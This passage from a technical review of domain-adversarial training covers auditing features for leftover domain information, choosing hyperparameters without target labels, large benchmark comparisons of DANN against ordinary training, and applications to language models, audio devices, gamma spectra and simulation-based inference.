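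Testing the features with several kinds of classifier is better than using only one. In the earlier example of a feature that is 1 or 3 in the source and always 2 in the target, logistic regression outputs 0.5 every time, while a small neural network can separate the domains perfectly. Moyer and colleagues used classifiers with zero to three hidden layers. The features should also be rescaled before the test, because an extractor can make a feature that reveals the domain very small without removing it.

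*Decodable but Not Accessible* (Tran, August 2026) found the same pattern in 13 networks trained with gradient reversal to classify skin lesions, with one public image collection as the source and another as the target. Tran trained logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest to predict an image's collection from each network's 16 features, and scored them by cross-validation, so that every image was tested by a classifier that had not trained on it. AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen target image gets a higher "target" score than a randomly chosen source image, is 0.5 for guessing. Here it was between 0.72 and 0.81, even though the networks had been trained to make the two collections indistinguishable.

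Tran also tried to detect target images by their distance from the source features, without using domain labels. These scores had an AUROC of about 0.4, so target images tended to be slightly closer to the source features than source images were. A measure that doesn't learn from domain labels can therefore miss information that a trained classifier can easily detect.

Two other papers add useful controls. *Reduced latent leakage does not reliably predict lower likelihood bias* (2026), a study of particle-collider data, used a classifier to tell five domains apart, where guessing would score 0.2. The classifier scored 0.247 on the real features, 0.200 after the domain labels were shuffled, and 1.0 when the domain was added to the features. Shuffling the labels checks for a spurious signal, and adding the domain checks that the classifier can learn it at all. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings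 Reveal?* (2026) tests whether audio features reveal the speaker or the speaker's gender. It uses unseen recordings, repeats each test over several random splits, and reports balanced accuracy, which gives every class the same weight.

An audit needs a large test set to detect a small leak. With 10,000 examples split equally between two domains, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, so 56% is far above chance. With 200 examples, the standard error is 3.5 points, and 56% could be luck.

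If new classifiers trained to predict the domain also stay near chance on enough held-out data, the features probably contain little domain information that those kinds of classifiers can use. A more flexible classifier, or one with more training data, might still find some. The result also does not show that the classes match across domains.

Any domain information that can be recovered from the features is a failure for privacy, but it may do no harm in adaptation if the label predictor ignores it. The collider study found that reducing this leakage did not reliably reduce the bias in the final physical estimates.

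## 2020–2023: large comparisons under equal tuning

Anyone who uses domain-adversarial training has to choose the adversarial weight λ, the learning rate and when to stop, without target labels to check the choice. Target accuracy often falls late in training, and too large a λ can ruin the classifier. Choosing λ by source accuracy tends to give a small value, since the adversarial loss competes with the label loss, while choosing it by how well the features confuse the discriminator tends to give a large one. Both are easy to measure, but neither measure shows whether, for example, target 3s have features close to those of source 3s or source 8s.

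Researchers have therefore proposed scores that estimate target accuracy without labels. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) calls such a score a validator and one that uses the target labels an oracle.

### Reverse validation

For their product-review experiments, Ganin and colleagues used reverse validation:

1. Set aside a tenth of the examples from each domain, and train a classifier on the rest as usual.
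2. Label the target training examples with this classifier.
3. Swap the domains. Train a reverse classifier with the same settings, using the newly labelled target examples as its source and the original source examples, without their labels, as its target.
4. Measure the reverse classifier's error on the source examples set aside in step 1.

They repeated this for nine values of λ between 0.01 and 1 and two hidden layer sizes, and kept the settings with the lowest reverse error. The most common choice of λ was about 0.31. For the image networks, this search would have taken too much computation, so they used the fixed schedule for λ.

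The reverse classifier can do well even when the labels from step 2 are mostly wrong, because two mistakes can cancel out. In the earlier example of swapped classes, adaptation labels every target 3 as an 8 and every target 8 as a 3. When the reverse classifier adapts back, the shortest match pairs the source 3s with the target 8s, which are now labeled 3. The reverse error is therefore 0 even though the target error is 100%.

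Ganin and colleagues also got better accuracy when the reverse classifier started from the first classifier's weights. This may make the test too easy, because those weights already classify the source data well.

### Weighting the source errors

Importance weighting can also help to choose settings, because the weighted source error estimates the target error. Older versions computed the weights from the inputs or from fixed features, where the domains may hardly overlap. You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, computed them from the adapted features. Their method, deep embedded validation (DEV), gets each weight $w_i$ from a domain classifier's probabilities, as some of the earlier reweighting methods do. With $\ell_i$ as the loss on source validation example $i$ and $\bar w$ as the average weight, the estimate is

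$$\hat R=\frac1n\sum_i w_i\ell_i+\eta(\bar w-1),\qquad \eta=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w\ell,w)}{\mathrm{Var}(w)}$$

The last term corrects for sampling error. The true weights average 1 over the source distribution, so a sample average above 1 means the sample contains too many target-like examples.

In the earlier covariate-shift example, digits with a bar have a weight of 0.375 and an error rate of 10%, and digits without one have a weight of 3.5 and an error rate of 20%. Suppose a validation sample of 1,000 source digits has 760 with a bar instead of the expected 800. The weighted error is then 19.65% and the average weight is 1.125. With $\eta=-0.212$, the correction is −2.65 points, which brings the estimate to 17%, the true target error.

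You and colleagues tested four ways of choosing λ and the learning rate for CDAN. The scores are averages over the six Office tasks.

| Rule for choosing the settings | CDAN's target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Lowest source error | 82.6% |
| Lowest weighted error, fixed pretrained features | 83.7% |
| Lowest weighted error, adapted features (DEV) | 87.8% |
| Lowest target error, using labels | 88.2% |

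The choice of rule changed CDAN's accuracy by 5.6 points, about as much as CDAN's original lead over DANN on this benchmark. Source error worked well for transfer between the SLR and webcam photographs, which are similar, but lowered accuracy by 7 points for transfer from Amazon to webcam.

DEV's estimate is unbiased only if the source features cover the target features and a given feature vector has the same label probabilities in both domains. Kaichao You and colleagues assume covariate shift between the inputs, but an extractor can turn that into conditional shift between the features. If it maps target 3s onto source 8s and target 8s onto source 3s, the features match, every weight is 1, and DEV returns the source error of 0, even though the classifier mislabels every target 3 and 8. DEV therefore cannot detect the failure that domain-adversarial training is most prone to. The score also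 becomes unstable when the weights hardly vary, because the formula divides by their variance.

### Tuning on target labels

Most published results avoid these problems by using labels that a real user would not have. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, examined 49 conference papers from 2015 to 2021, 35 of which had official code. In 30 of the 35, the code chose models by their accuracy on all the target labels. Only 11 of the 35 papers mentioned a selection rule, and only two of those used that rule in their code. Six papers claimed to use reverse validation or importance weighting, but the code for five of them used target labels.

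The practice continues in some recent work. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) notes that, for all the rival methods in one of its comparisons, the reported accuracy is the best one according to the target labels.

Choosing the best of many settings by their accuracy on target images inflates the measured accuracy, partly through luck. Suppose 100 settings all have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors. On 500 target images, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the best of the 100 would score about 84.5%. Real settings share many errors, which reduces the effect, but a method with more settings to try still has more chances to get a lucky score. The larger problem is that a method may work only in a narrow range of settings that its user has no way to find.

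Musgrave et al. and You et al. both add that anyone who has target labels should train on them. *Rethinking Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation* (2022) extends this into an objection to the whole unsupervised setting, because few practitioners would deploy a model without checking it on some labelled target images, and they could use a few of those for training.

### DomainBed: the test domain stays unseen

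Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine algorithms on domain generalisation, a problem related to unsupervised domain adaptation. The learner trains on labelled data from several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and then has to classify images from an unseen domain, such as sketches. In unsupervised domain adaptation, it would also have unlabelled sketches to train on. Without them, DANN's discriminator can only learn to tell the training domains from one another. Matching features across those domains helps with sketches only if sketches differ from the training domains in much the same way as those domains differ among themselves.

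"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite of seven image datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and test domain. They repeated the entire study three times, training 45,900 networks in total, and applied three selection rules to the same networks. The first rule measures accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and measures accuracy on it. The third, called the oracle, uses labels from the test domain, but only for the final network of each run. The baseline is ordinary training on all the training domains pooled.

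| Selection rule | Ordinary training | DANN | Class-conditional DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from training domains | 67.0% | 66.4% | 66.1% |
| Leave one training domain out | 63.8% | 61.2% | 61.1% |
| Test-domain labels | 68.9% | 68.2% | 68.7% |

The class-conditional version matches features separately within each true class. It is a different method from CDAN, which DomainBed's first release did not include.

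DANN was slightly behind ordinary training under every rule, and no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than a point on average. Most of DANN's larger deficit in the middle row comes from two artificial versions of MNIST, where its results varied widely between repetitions. On the other five datasets the deficit averages 0.8 points.

The baseline also beat earlier published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them. On Office-Home, for example, it scored 67.5% against 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger network, strong data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops and colour shifts) and careful tuning, and say the other methods might improve with the same techniques.

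### WILDS 2.0: hospitals, satellites and camera traps

In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples for the methods to use in adapting. The examples extended eight datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as a new hospital or country. They chose settings and stopping points using labelled data from validation domains separate from the training and test domains. This avoids tuning on the test labels, but it assumes that settings which suit one new hospital will suit another.

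They ran DANN on six of the datasets. Higher is better on every measure.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary training | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | Average F1 score over species | 32.2 | 31.9 |
| Land use in satellite images | Accuracy in the worst region | 34.8% | 34.6% |
| Tumours in tissue images | Accuracy | 82.0% | 68.4% |
| Wealth from satellite images | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | 0.49 | 0.33 |
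| Activity of molecules | Average precision | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| Star ratings of product reviews | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 54.2% | 53.3% |

DANN did worse on all six, though the differences on camera traps and land use are far smaller than the variation between runs. The tumour result is noisy too, with standard deviations of 7 to 9 points. In RLSbench, which also tuned without target labels, DANN beat the source-only model by almost ten points on tissue images from the same collection.

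Sagawa and colleagues checked their code on a shift from photographs to sketches in DomainNet, where DANN did beat ordinary training, so a faulty implementation is unlikely to explain the failures.

Two methods without a discriminator made better use of the unlabelled images. SwAV, which learns features from unlabelled images before training on labels, reached 91.4% on tumours. Noisy Student, which RLSbench also tested, reached 37.8% on land use. A network trained with the true labels of the "unlabelled" satellite images reached 58.7%, so the images held far more useful information than any method extracted.

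### Twenty papers under one protocol

Musgrave and colleagues re-implemented methods from 20 papers and ran them on benchmarks where adversarial methods had earlier done well. The 19 tasks were MNIST to MNIST-M, six from Office and twelve from Office-Home. Every run started from a network trained on the source. For each method and task, they tried taking features from two different layers, with 100 random settings for each layer, and chose the best by accuracy on the target labels. They measured final accuracy on a fifth of the target images, which they had not used for training or selection, and averaged five runs.

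| Method | MNIST → MNIST-M | Office | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 57.7% | 81.3% | 62.6% |
| DANN | 93.8% | 86.7% | 65.7% |
| CDAN | 88.1% | 85.3% | 66.0% |
| ADDA | 84.9% | 76.2% | 59.7% |
| Minimum class confusion | 63.1% | 87.9% | 69.8% |

DANN works on these tasks with good settings, but its gain on Office-Home is modest. More than two-thirds of that gain comes from the three tasks with clip art as the target. On two of the twelve tasks, DANN did slightly worse than no adaptation.

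CDAN's advantage over DANN almost vanished in Musgrave and colleagues' comparison. Long and colleagues had reported that CDAN with entropy weights beat DANN by 5.5 points on Office and 8.2 on Office-Home. Musgrave and colleagues got similar scores for CDAN but much higher ones for DANN, which rose from 82.2% to 86.7% on Office and from 57.6% to 65.7% on Office-Home. Papers on several later methods, including f-DAL, had used the lower DANN figures as a baseline. The source-only model improved even more on Office-Home, from 46.1% to 62.6%. The two papers calculate accuracy differently, but Musgrave and colleagues found that such choices usually change the averages by only a point or so. Better starting weights may explain part of the rise.

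Newer methods' leads over DANN also shrank. In papers from 2021, the best method's average lead reached 20.3 points on one Office-Home task. The largest lead in the new runs was 7.9 points, achieved by minimum class confusion, which has no discriminator and penalises predictions that split probability between classes. This method barely helped on MNIST-M, where DANN gained 36 points.

### The cost of selecting without labels

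Musgrave and colleagues then repeated the search on 11 of the tasks with three label-free scores, one of them DEV. Another, information maximisation, is

$$\mathrm{IM}=H(\bar p)-\frac1N\sum_i H(p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the list of class probabilities for target image $i$, $\bar p$ is their average and $H$ is the entropy. The score is high when each prediction is confident and the predicted classes are evenly spread. A network that confidently swaps equally common 3s and 8s gets the maximum for two classes, 0.693.

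Soft neighbourhood density is high when each target feature has many close neighbours, so a network that gives every target image the same features scores very well. On all 11 tasks, the network with the highest score was no better than guessing, even after Musgrave and colleagues had excluded every network whose source accuracy was below 98% of the source-only model's.

With that exclusion in place and DANN as the fixed method, the average loss compared with selection by target labels was:

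| Score | DANN's loss, in points | Standard deviation between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DEV | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Information maximisation | 9.3 | 6.9 |
| Soft neighbourhood density | 11.5 | 14.4 |

With settings chosen using target labels, DANN beat the source-only model by an average of about 7.7 points on the same 11 tasks, or 4.9 without MNIST-M. The gains and losses come from different runs and different target images, so one can't simply subtract them. Still, a user who tunes DANN in any of these ways could easily lose most of its benefit on object photographs. The table of losses does not include CDAN.

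DEV performed poorly here, but in tests by You and colleagues it nearly matched selection by target labels. Those tests were much easier because the candidates for CDAN had λ between 0.5 and 1.5, close to the default of 1, whereas the 100 random settings here included many that ruined the network's performance.

### Why the comparisons disagree about DANN

All three groups found that ordinary training, done carefully, is a much stronger baseline than earlier papers had suggested, and that results depend heavily on how researchers select the model. Their results for DANN differ. It gained 3 to 36 points in the experiments of Musgrave and colleagues, lost slightly in DomainBed, and lost from a fraction of a point to almost 14 points of accuracy in WILDS.

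DANN's small deficit on DomainBed is the easiest result to explain. DANN had no target data there, so the deficit is weak evidence about unsupervised domain adaptation. The WILDS results are harder to dismiss, though defenders of adversarial alignment can raise several objections to them.

DANN was designed for one source and one target, but each WILDS dataset contains many domains, and Sagawa and colleagues suggest that methods that use this structure might do better. They tested no adversarial method newer than DANN. For camera traps, the unlabelled photographs came from extra cameras instead of the target ones. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also question the standard benchmarks, remarking that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would simply label a few, and that hospitals or cities would make better test cases.

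Pretraining leaves less room for alignment to improve accuracy. Most of the image networks started from ImageNet weights, so their features already covered a wide range of photographs. DANN's largest gain in the table by Musgrave and colleagues came on MNIST-M, where the network had been trained only on MNIST. Pretraining explains small gains better than drops in accuracy, however, and practitioners would normally use pretrained weights anyway.

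Data augmentation can also remove the difference that the discriminator is meant to find. Random colour shifts, which imitate differences in how hospitals stain tissue, raised the score of ordinary training on tumour images from 70.8% to 82.0%. DANN scored 68.4% with the same augmentation. For molecules, Sagawa and colleagues used no augmentation, and DANN scored 7.9 points below ordinary training.

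The most serious objection is that an equal tuning budget may be too small for DANN, which has more settings than ordinary training and is more sensitive to them. If 2% of the search space works well, 20 random trials have a 33% chance of hitting it, and 100 trials have an 87% chance. Using the same optimiser and batch size for every method, as Musgrave and colleagues did, can also hurt, and they admit that some methods may need others. DANN's good results with their large search and target labels suggest that alignment often can help where a small search would miss it. But a larger search is only useful if the good setting can be recognised, and how to do that without target labels remains unsolved.

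### Comparisons since 2024

*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) mostly supports this picture. It compares mainly older methods that don't train deep networks, but it also tests DANN on four datasets with label-free selection. One of these, a brain-signal dataset, has four classes and only 288 recordings per domain.

| Dataset | Source-only | DANN | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|
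| MNIST and USPS | 85% | 90% | 98% |
| Office | 77% | 79% | 96% |
| Office-Home | 58% | 59% | 83% |
| Brain signals | 54% | 41% | 56% |

In Lalou and colleagues' table, DANN lost 13 points on brain signals, although they write that it improved on all the datasets. They used only one outer split of the data for the deep networks, too few for a significance test, so gains of one or two points are weak evidence of improvement. The figures may also be slightly too high, because for each method they chose the label-free score that gave the highest average target accuracy.

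They also measured how closely each score tracked target accuracy across many methods and datasets. The correlation was 0.71 for circular validation, which rests on the same idea as reverse validation, 0.56 for importance weighting on the inputs, and at most 0.06 for DEV and soft neighbourhood density. They left out circular validation for deep networks because it requires training every network twice.

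Researchers in 2026 still choose DANN's settings in very different ways. *Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification* (2026) tunes DANN and CDAN on source validation data, the rule that lowered CDAN's score by more than five points in You and colleagues' tests. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) supplements its main selection rule with leave-one-domain-out validation, which needs several labelled source domains. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a study of how people rate images, sets the schedule for DANN and CDAN so that the discriminator's accuracy stays near 50%. This needs no target labels, but a newly trained discriminator can still separate the domains even when the original one is at 50%.

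## Since 2020: adversarial alignment with pretrained networks and in scientific data

The very large collections of text, images or sound used for pretraining often include data similar to the target domain. A pretrained network's features may therefore transfer without adaptation, in which case adding a discriminator would help little.

### Reviews and rumours with BERT

Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Transformer Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, tested domain-adversarial training with BERT, a language model trained to predict hidden words in a large body of text, and DistilBERT, a smaller version. They classified Amazon reviews of four kinds of product as positive or negative, and 5,802 tweets about five news events as rumours or not. Each kind of product or news event was a domain. For each task, they trained on all the domains but one and tested on the one left out. They also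 gave the discriminator unlabelled texts from the left-out domain. They placed a gradient reversal layer after either the last layer of the language model or an earlier one.

| Model | Reviews, accuracy | Rumours, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 89.5% | 62.3 |
| DistilBERT, reversal after layer 3 | 89.6% | 61.7 |
| DistilBERT, reversal after layer 6 (last) | 89.3% | 61.4 |
| BERT | 91.0% | 63.3 |
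| BERT, reversal after layer 4 | 90.8% | 62.8 |
| BERT, reversal after layer 12 (last) | 90.6% | 62.5 |

The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases found. Adversarial training lowered the score in seven of the eight comparisons, by at most one point. Pretraining mattered far more, since DistilBERT without any adaptation scored ten points higher on the reviews than an earlier convolutional network with an adversarial loss, which averaged 79.2%.

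Wright and Augenstein take this as a sign that large pretrained language models are already fairly robust across domains. A ceiling on the task doesn't explain the result for rumours, because averaging the predictions of several networks, most of them specialised in one source event, raised DistilBERT's F1 score to 64.1. But the discriminator may have had too little influence on training to show an effect, because they followed earlier work in giving the domain loss a weight of 0.003, whereas the schedule of Ganin and Lempitsky rises to 1. Their plots showed that the features had moved somewhat, but they didn't train a new classifier to measure how much domain information was left.

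### Contrastive pretraining, which leaves the domains apart

Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one that developed the Wasserstein critic, asked in *Connect, Not Collapse* whether features need to match at all. They used contrastive pretraining, which makes two randomly altered versions of each image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. It trains the network to give those two versions similar features and to give versions of different images dissimilar ones. They pretrained on unlabelled source and target images together, then trained on the source labels as usual. They used no discriminator or other term that compared the domains.

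All three methods in the table below use the same strong augmentation, and none starts from ImageNet weights. Living-17 and Entity-30 are datasets built from ImageNet. In each, the source and target contain different subtypes of the same classes, such as different breeds of dog.

| Task | Source-only | DANN | Contrastive pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, 12 pairs | 37.7% | 45.8% | 44.9% |
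| Living-17 | 63.3% | 71.3% | 75.1% |
| Entity-30 | 52.5% | 57.5% | 62.0% |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 55.2% | 75.4% |

Contrastive pretraining performed slightly worse than DANN on DomainNet and better on the other benchmarks. The comparison in the last row is looser because it used an existing contrastive network trained only on CIFAR images. Much of DANN's performance also came from stronger augmentation. With its usual, milder augmentation, it reached only 38.4% on DomainNet.

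Shen and colleagues then trained new classifiers to identify which of two DomainNet domains an image came from, comparing images of the same class. The error was 7.5% on the contrastive features and 13.6% on DANN's, which the proxy formula converts to distances of 1.70 and 1.45 out of a maximum of 2. The domain was therefore clearly harder to identify from DANN's features, though still easy, even though the two sets of features gave nearly the same target accuracy.

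### Why separate domains can share a classifier

Their explanation starts with how the alterations change an image. Suppose the source contains sketches of clocks and butterflies, and the target contains photographs of both. A tight crop of a clock may show only a curve that could belong to a butterfly's wing, and removing the colour from a photograph makes it look more like a sketch. The alterations therefore connect the four groups of images, some pairs more strongly than others.

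Take one altered version that looks like a clock sketch, and ask what the other version of the same image looks like. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 for a clock sketch, 0.2 for a clock photograph, 0.15 for a butterfly sketch and 0.05 for a butterfly photograph, and that the other three groups follow the same pattern. The loss that Shen and colleagues analyse is

$$L=-2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(x)^\top\phi(x^+)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')\right)^2\right]$$

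where $x$ and $x^+$ are two versions of one image and $x'$ comes from an image drawn at random. The best features for this loss are the leading eigenvectors of the table of connection probabilities. With four groups there are four of these, each a pattern of plus and minus signs:

| Pattern | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + | + | + | + | 1.0 |
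| Class | + | − | + | − | 0.6 |
| Domain | + | + | − | − | 0.5 |
| Mixed | + | − | − | + | 0.3 |

A pattern's strength is the total probability of the groups that share the clock sketch's sign minus the total probability of the others. For the class pattern, this is 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.6.

A network with three features keeps the three strongest patterns and drops the mixed one. The label predictor then trains on sketches only. The domain feature is the same for all sketches, so it can't separate clocks from butterflies, and a maximum-margin predictor uses only the class feature. That feature has the same sign for clock photographs as for clock sketches, so every photograph gets the right label, even though a discriminator could use the domain feature to identify every image's domain.

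Swapping two of the probabilities means that a clock sketch connects to a clock photograph with probability 0.05 and to a butterfly photograph with probability 0.2. The class pattern's strength then falls to 0.3 and the mixed pattern's rises to 0.6, so the network drops the class pattern instead. The mixed pattern still separates the sketches perfectly, but it misclassifies every photograph.

Success therefore requires that an alteration be most likely to leave both class and domain unchanged, and least likely to change both. Shen and colleagues prove that under this condition, in a model that draws the connections at random, the target error shrinks as the number of examples grows, for any number of classes. They also prove that a linear classifier can still identify the domain from the features. The 2010 bound does not predict the falling target error, because its divergence term is large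 for features that reveal the domain.

They checked the condition on real images by training classifiers to separate pairs of groups, taking a high error as a sign of a strong connection. The ordering held on Living-17 and DomainNet, and also when they fine-tuned CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned images, as the classifier. On DomainNet, CLIP's error was 4.6% for groups that differed only in domain, 1.4% for those that differed only in class and 0.5% for those that differed in both.

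Ratios of these estimates accounted for 78% of the variation in accuracy gains across the 12 DomainNet pairs, though that figure comes from fitting two parameters to 12 points. An experiment that changed the pretraining data gives better evidence. Pretraining only on the images that a domain classifier could most easily assign to a domain, which removes the images that bridge the domains, reduced accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

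Like $\lambda^*$, the condition cannot be checked without the classes of target images. The experiments also do not settle what large-scale pretraining does, since each network was trained on little beyond the two domains, though adding unlabelled images from related domains raised accuracy on DomainNet from 44.9% to 51.7%.

### Contrastive learning with a discriminator

If contrastive learning keeps useful structure and a discriminator removes differences between domains, one could train on both. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, published such a method in October. In its first stage, the feature extractor minimises

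$$L_{contrastive}-\lambda L_d$$

on unlabelled images from both domains, with a gradient reversal layer for the second term. The second stage freezes the extractor and fits a label predictor to the source labels. The contrastive loss takes over the label loss's job of ruling out identical features for every image, because it penalises similar features for different images.

Jiao and colleagues prove an error bound with a term that shrinks as $m^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, where $m$ is the number of labelled examples, $d$ is the number of features, and $\beta$ measures how smooth the ideal functions are. They stress that the exponent depends on $d$ rather than on the much larger number of pixels. But with $\beta=1$ and the 256 features they used on Office, the exponent is 1/258, so halving this term would take $2^{258}$ times as many labels. The step from source error to target error also assumes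 no conditional shift between the features.

The experiments are mixed. Without pretrained weights, the ResNet version beat DANN on four of six Office tasks. DANN won the other two by 16 to 19 points, and so had the higher average, 29.1% against 24.7%. With pretrained weights, averages over six pairs of domains from each benchmark were:

| Pretrained network and method | Office | Office-Home | DomainNet |
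|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, source-only | 72.0% | 53.8% | 32.1% |
| ResNet, DANN | 73.5% | 53.6% | 42.5% |
| Vision transformer, no adaptation | 91.9% | 80.6% | 44.2% |
| Vision transformer, contrastive-adversarial | 88.6% | 74.7% | 37.1% |

The new method made the vision transformer worse on all 18 of these pairs. It helped in one of seven further tests with several source domains. The table doesn't show whether the discriminator caused the decline, because freezing the features or 800 passes of contrastive training could also have damaged good pretrained weights. Jiao and colleagues leave tests of the separate components to later work.

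The same table contains one of the better results for DANN with a pretrained network. On DomainNet, DANN beat the source-only ResNet on all six pairs, by 10.4 points on average. But DANN made almost no difference on the other two benchmarks, and switching from the ResNet to a vision transformer helped more than DANN did on all three. The comparison does not include DANN with the vision transformer, which would have been the most informative row.

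### One recording device to another

*Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification* reports such a test for sound, using recordings of ten kinds of place, such as parks and metro stations. The source is 10,215 labelled recordings from one device. Each of five other devices, two real and three simulated, is a target with 750 unlabelled recordings for training and 330 for testing. PaSST, a transformer, was pretrained on ImageNet and about two million sound clips. DcaseNet, a convolutional network, was pretrained on smaller sound collections, and a small convolutional network was not pretrained. The last three columns average over the five target devices.

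| Network | Same device | Source-only | DANN | CDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaSST | 84.5% | 63.9% | 72.0% | Failed |
| DcaseNet | 72.2% | 56.7% | 69.7% | 70.4% |
| Small network, no pretraining | 61.2% | 24.5% | 31.5% | 38.2% |

Here a discriminator improved on large-scale pretraining alone. PaSST lost about 20 points of accuracy when the device changed, and DANN recovered 8 of them. The gain was close to zero on one simulated device and 8.5 to 13 points on the others. The size of the test set alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the average gain is more reliable than the gain on any single device.

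DANN lowered the small network's accuracy on two of the simulated devices, to 20% and 18%. CDAN did better there but failed to converge on PaSST, where the classifier collapsed. The researchers suggest that this happened because CDAN relies on predicted classes and a transformer's predictions vary more. Wrong predictions alone can't explain the failure, because PaSST started with 64% of its target predictions correct, while CDAN worked on a network that started with 25%.

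### Simulated gamma spectra to measured ones

In many scientific problems, simulations can provide a labelled source domain, and unlabelled measurements are the target. Radioactive isotopes emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, and a detector records a spectrum of how many arrive at each energy. Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen (2026), in *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy*, used about 1.4 million simulated spectra as the source for each of two handheld detectors, one with a lanthanum bromide crystal and one with sodium iodide. The targets were 15,091 and 10,440 measured spectra, with 32 isotopes to identify. In a third task, both domains were simulated with different software, and each spectrum combined up to 14 of 55 isotopes.

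They compared seven adaptation methods on five networks: a plain multilayer network, a convolutional network and three transformers. For each combination, they searched 100 settings and did ten training runs. The scores in the table are averages over the five networks. For mixtures, the score is 1 minus half the sum of the absolute errors in the estimated proportions.

| Method | Lanthanum bromide | Sodium iodide | Simulated mixtures |
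|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 76.7% | 76.4% | 0.642 |
| DANN | 91.4% | 89.7% | 0.671 |
| Matching means (MMD) | 88.4% | 88.7% | 0.643 |
| Matching covariances (CORAL) | 86.3% | 86.4% | 0.636 |
| Contrastive learning on the target | 85.3% | 86.3% | 0.616 |
| ADDA | 83.2% | 82.1% | 0.650 |
| Optimal transport of features and labels | 80.9% | 84.2% | 0.574 |
| Consistency under noise (Mean Teacher) | 78.5% | 79.3% | 0.578 |
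| Trained on target | 100% | 100% | 0.890 |

DANN had the best average in every column. It closed 63% and 56% of the gap for the two detectors but only 12% for the mixtures. MMD came close on the measured spectra and beat DANN on some networks, so the results only modestly favor an adversary over a simpler distance. For the convolutional network, CORAL worked best on both detectors, and no method helped on mixtures.

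Contrastive learning performed worse than DANN here, and Shen and colleagues' account suggests why. Lalor and colleagues applied contrastive learning only to target spectra, and they altered those spectra only by redrawing the random counting noise. That would hardly make a measured spectrum look like a simulated one, so it would create few connections between the domains.

Some features of the design favour adaptation. The measured spectra came from a few standard arrangements of source and shielding, and a network trained with target labels makes no errors on them, so the task is easy once the detector's characteristics are known. The target validation spectra also had labels, which were kept for evaluation. If the search over adaptation settings used those labels, the scores are better than a user without labels could expect.

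Overlap between the domains in a plot predicted accuracy poorly. For one transformer on the simulated mixtures, DANN visibly merged the two sets of features, but the score rose only from 0.653 to 0.691. On lanthanum bromide, the plot hardly changed, while accuracy rose from 75.4% to 89.8%.

### Preserving the parameter behind a measurement

Scientists also use simulators to estimate continuous quantities, such as a pendulum's natural frequency. In simulation-based inference, a network trains on simulated measurements with known parameters and learns to output a probability distribution over those parameters. If the simulator leaves something out, such as friction, the network can assign high probability to the wrong values when given real measurements.

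Jang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Preserving Domain Transfer with Unlabeled Data in Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference*, addressed this in May with a method called SPIN. Instead of aligning features, it translates whole measurements, much as CyCADA translates images. One network $G_{sr}$ makes simulated measurements look real, and another, $G_{rs}$, makes real ones look simulated, each against a discriminator. SPIN adds a term that sends a simulated measurement $x_s$ on a round trip and asks whether its known parameter $\theta$ is still recoverable:

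$$L_{info}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q\left(\theta\mid G_{rs}(G_{sr}(x_s))\right)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the network that estimates the parameters $\theta$. Lowering this loss raises a lower bound on the information about $\theta$ in the translated measurement. After training, $G_{rs}$ translates a real measurement and $q$ estimates $\theta$ from the result.

The table gives the typical error in the estimated parameters, averaged over five runs. Each row has its own units. The epidemic simulator differs from its target only in a delay to weekend reports, and the two tunnels are physical devices with imperfect simulators.

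| Task | No adaptation | MMD | DANN | SPIN without $L_{info}$ | SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 0.059 | 0.058 | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.059 |
| Pendulum with friction | 0.774 | 0.514 | 0.572 | 0.344 | 0.287 |
| Wind tunnel | 7.77 | 4.11 | 4.35 | 4.13 | 4.10 |
| Light tunnel | 66.2 | 57.5 | 47.6 | 40.4 | 35.3 |

DANN cut the error by 26% to 44% on the three tasks with a sizeable gap between simulation and target. Translation did much better than DANN on the pendulum and the light tunnel. Adding $L_{info}$ cut the error on those two tasks by a further 13% to 17%, but it barely changed the error on the wind tunnel, where it mainly made the network less overconfident. No method helped on the epidemic task, presumably because the simulator was already nearly right.

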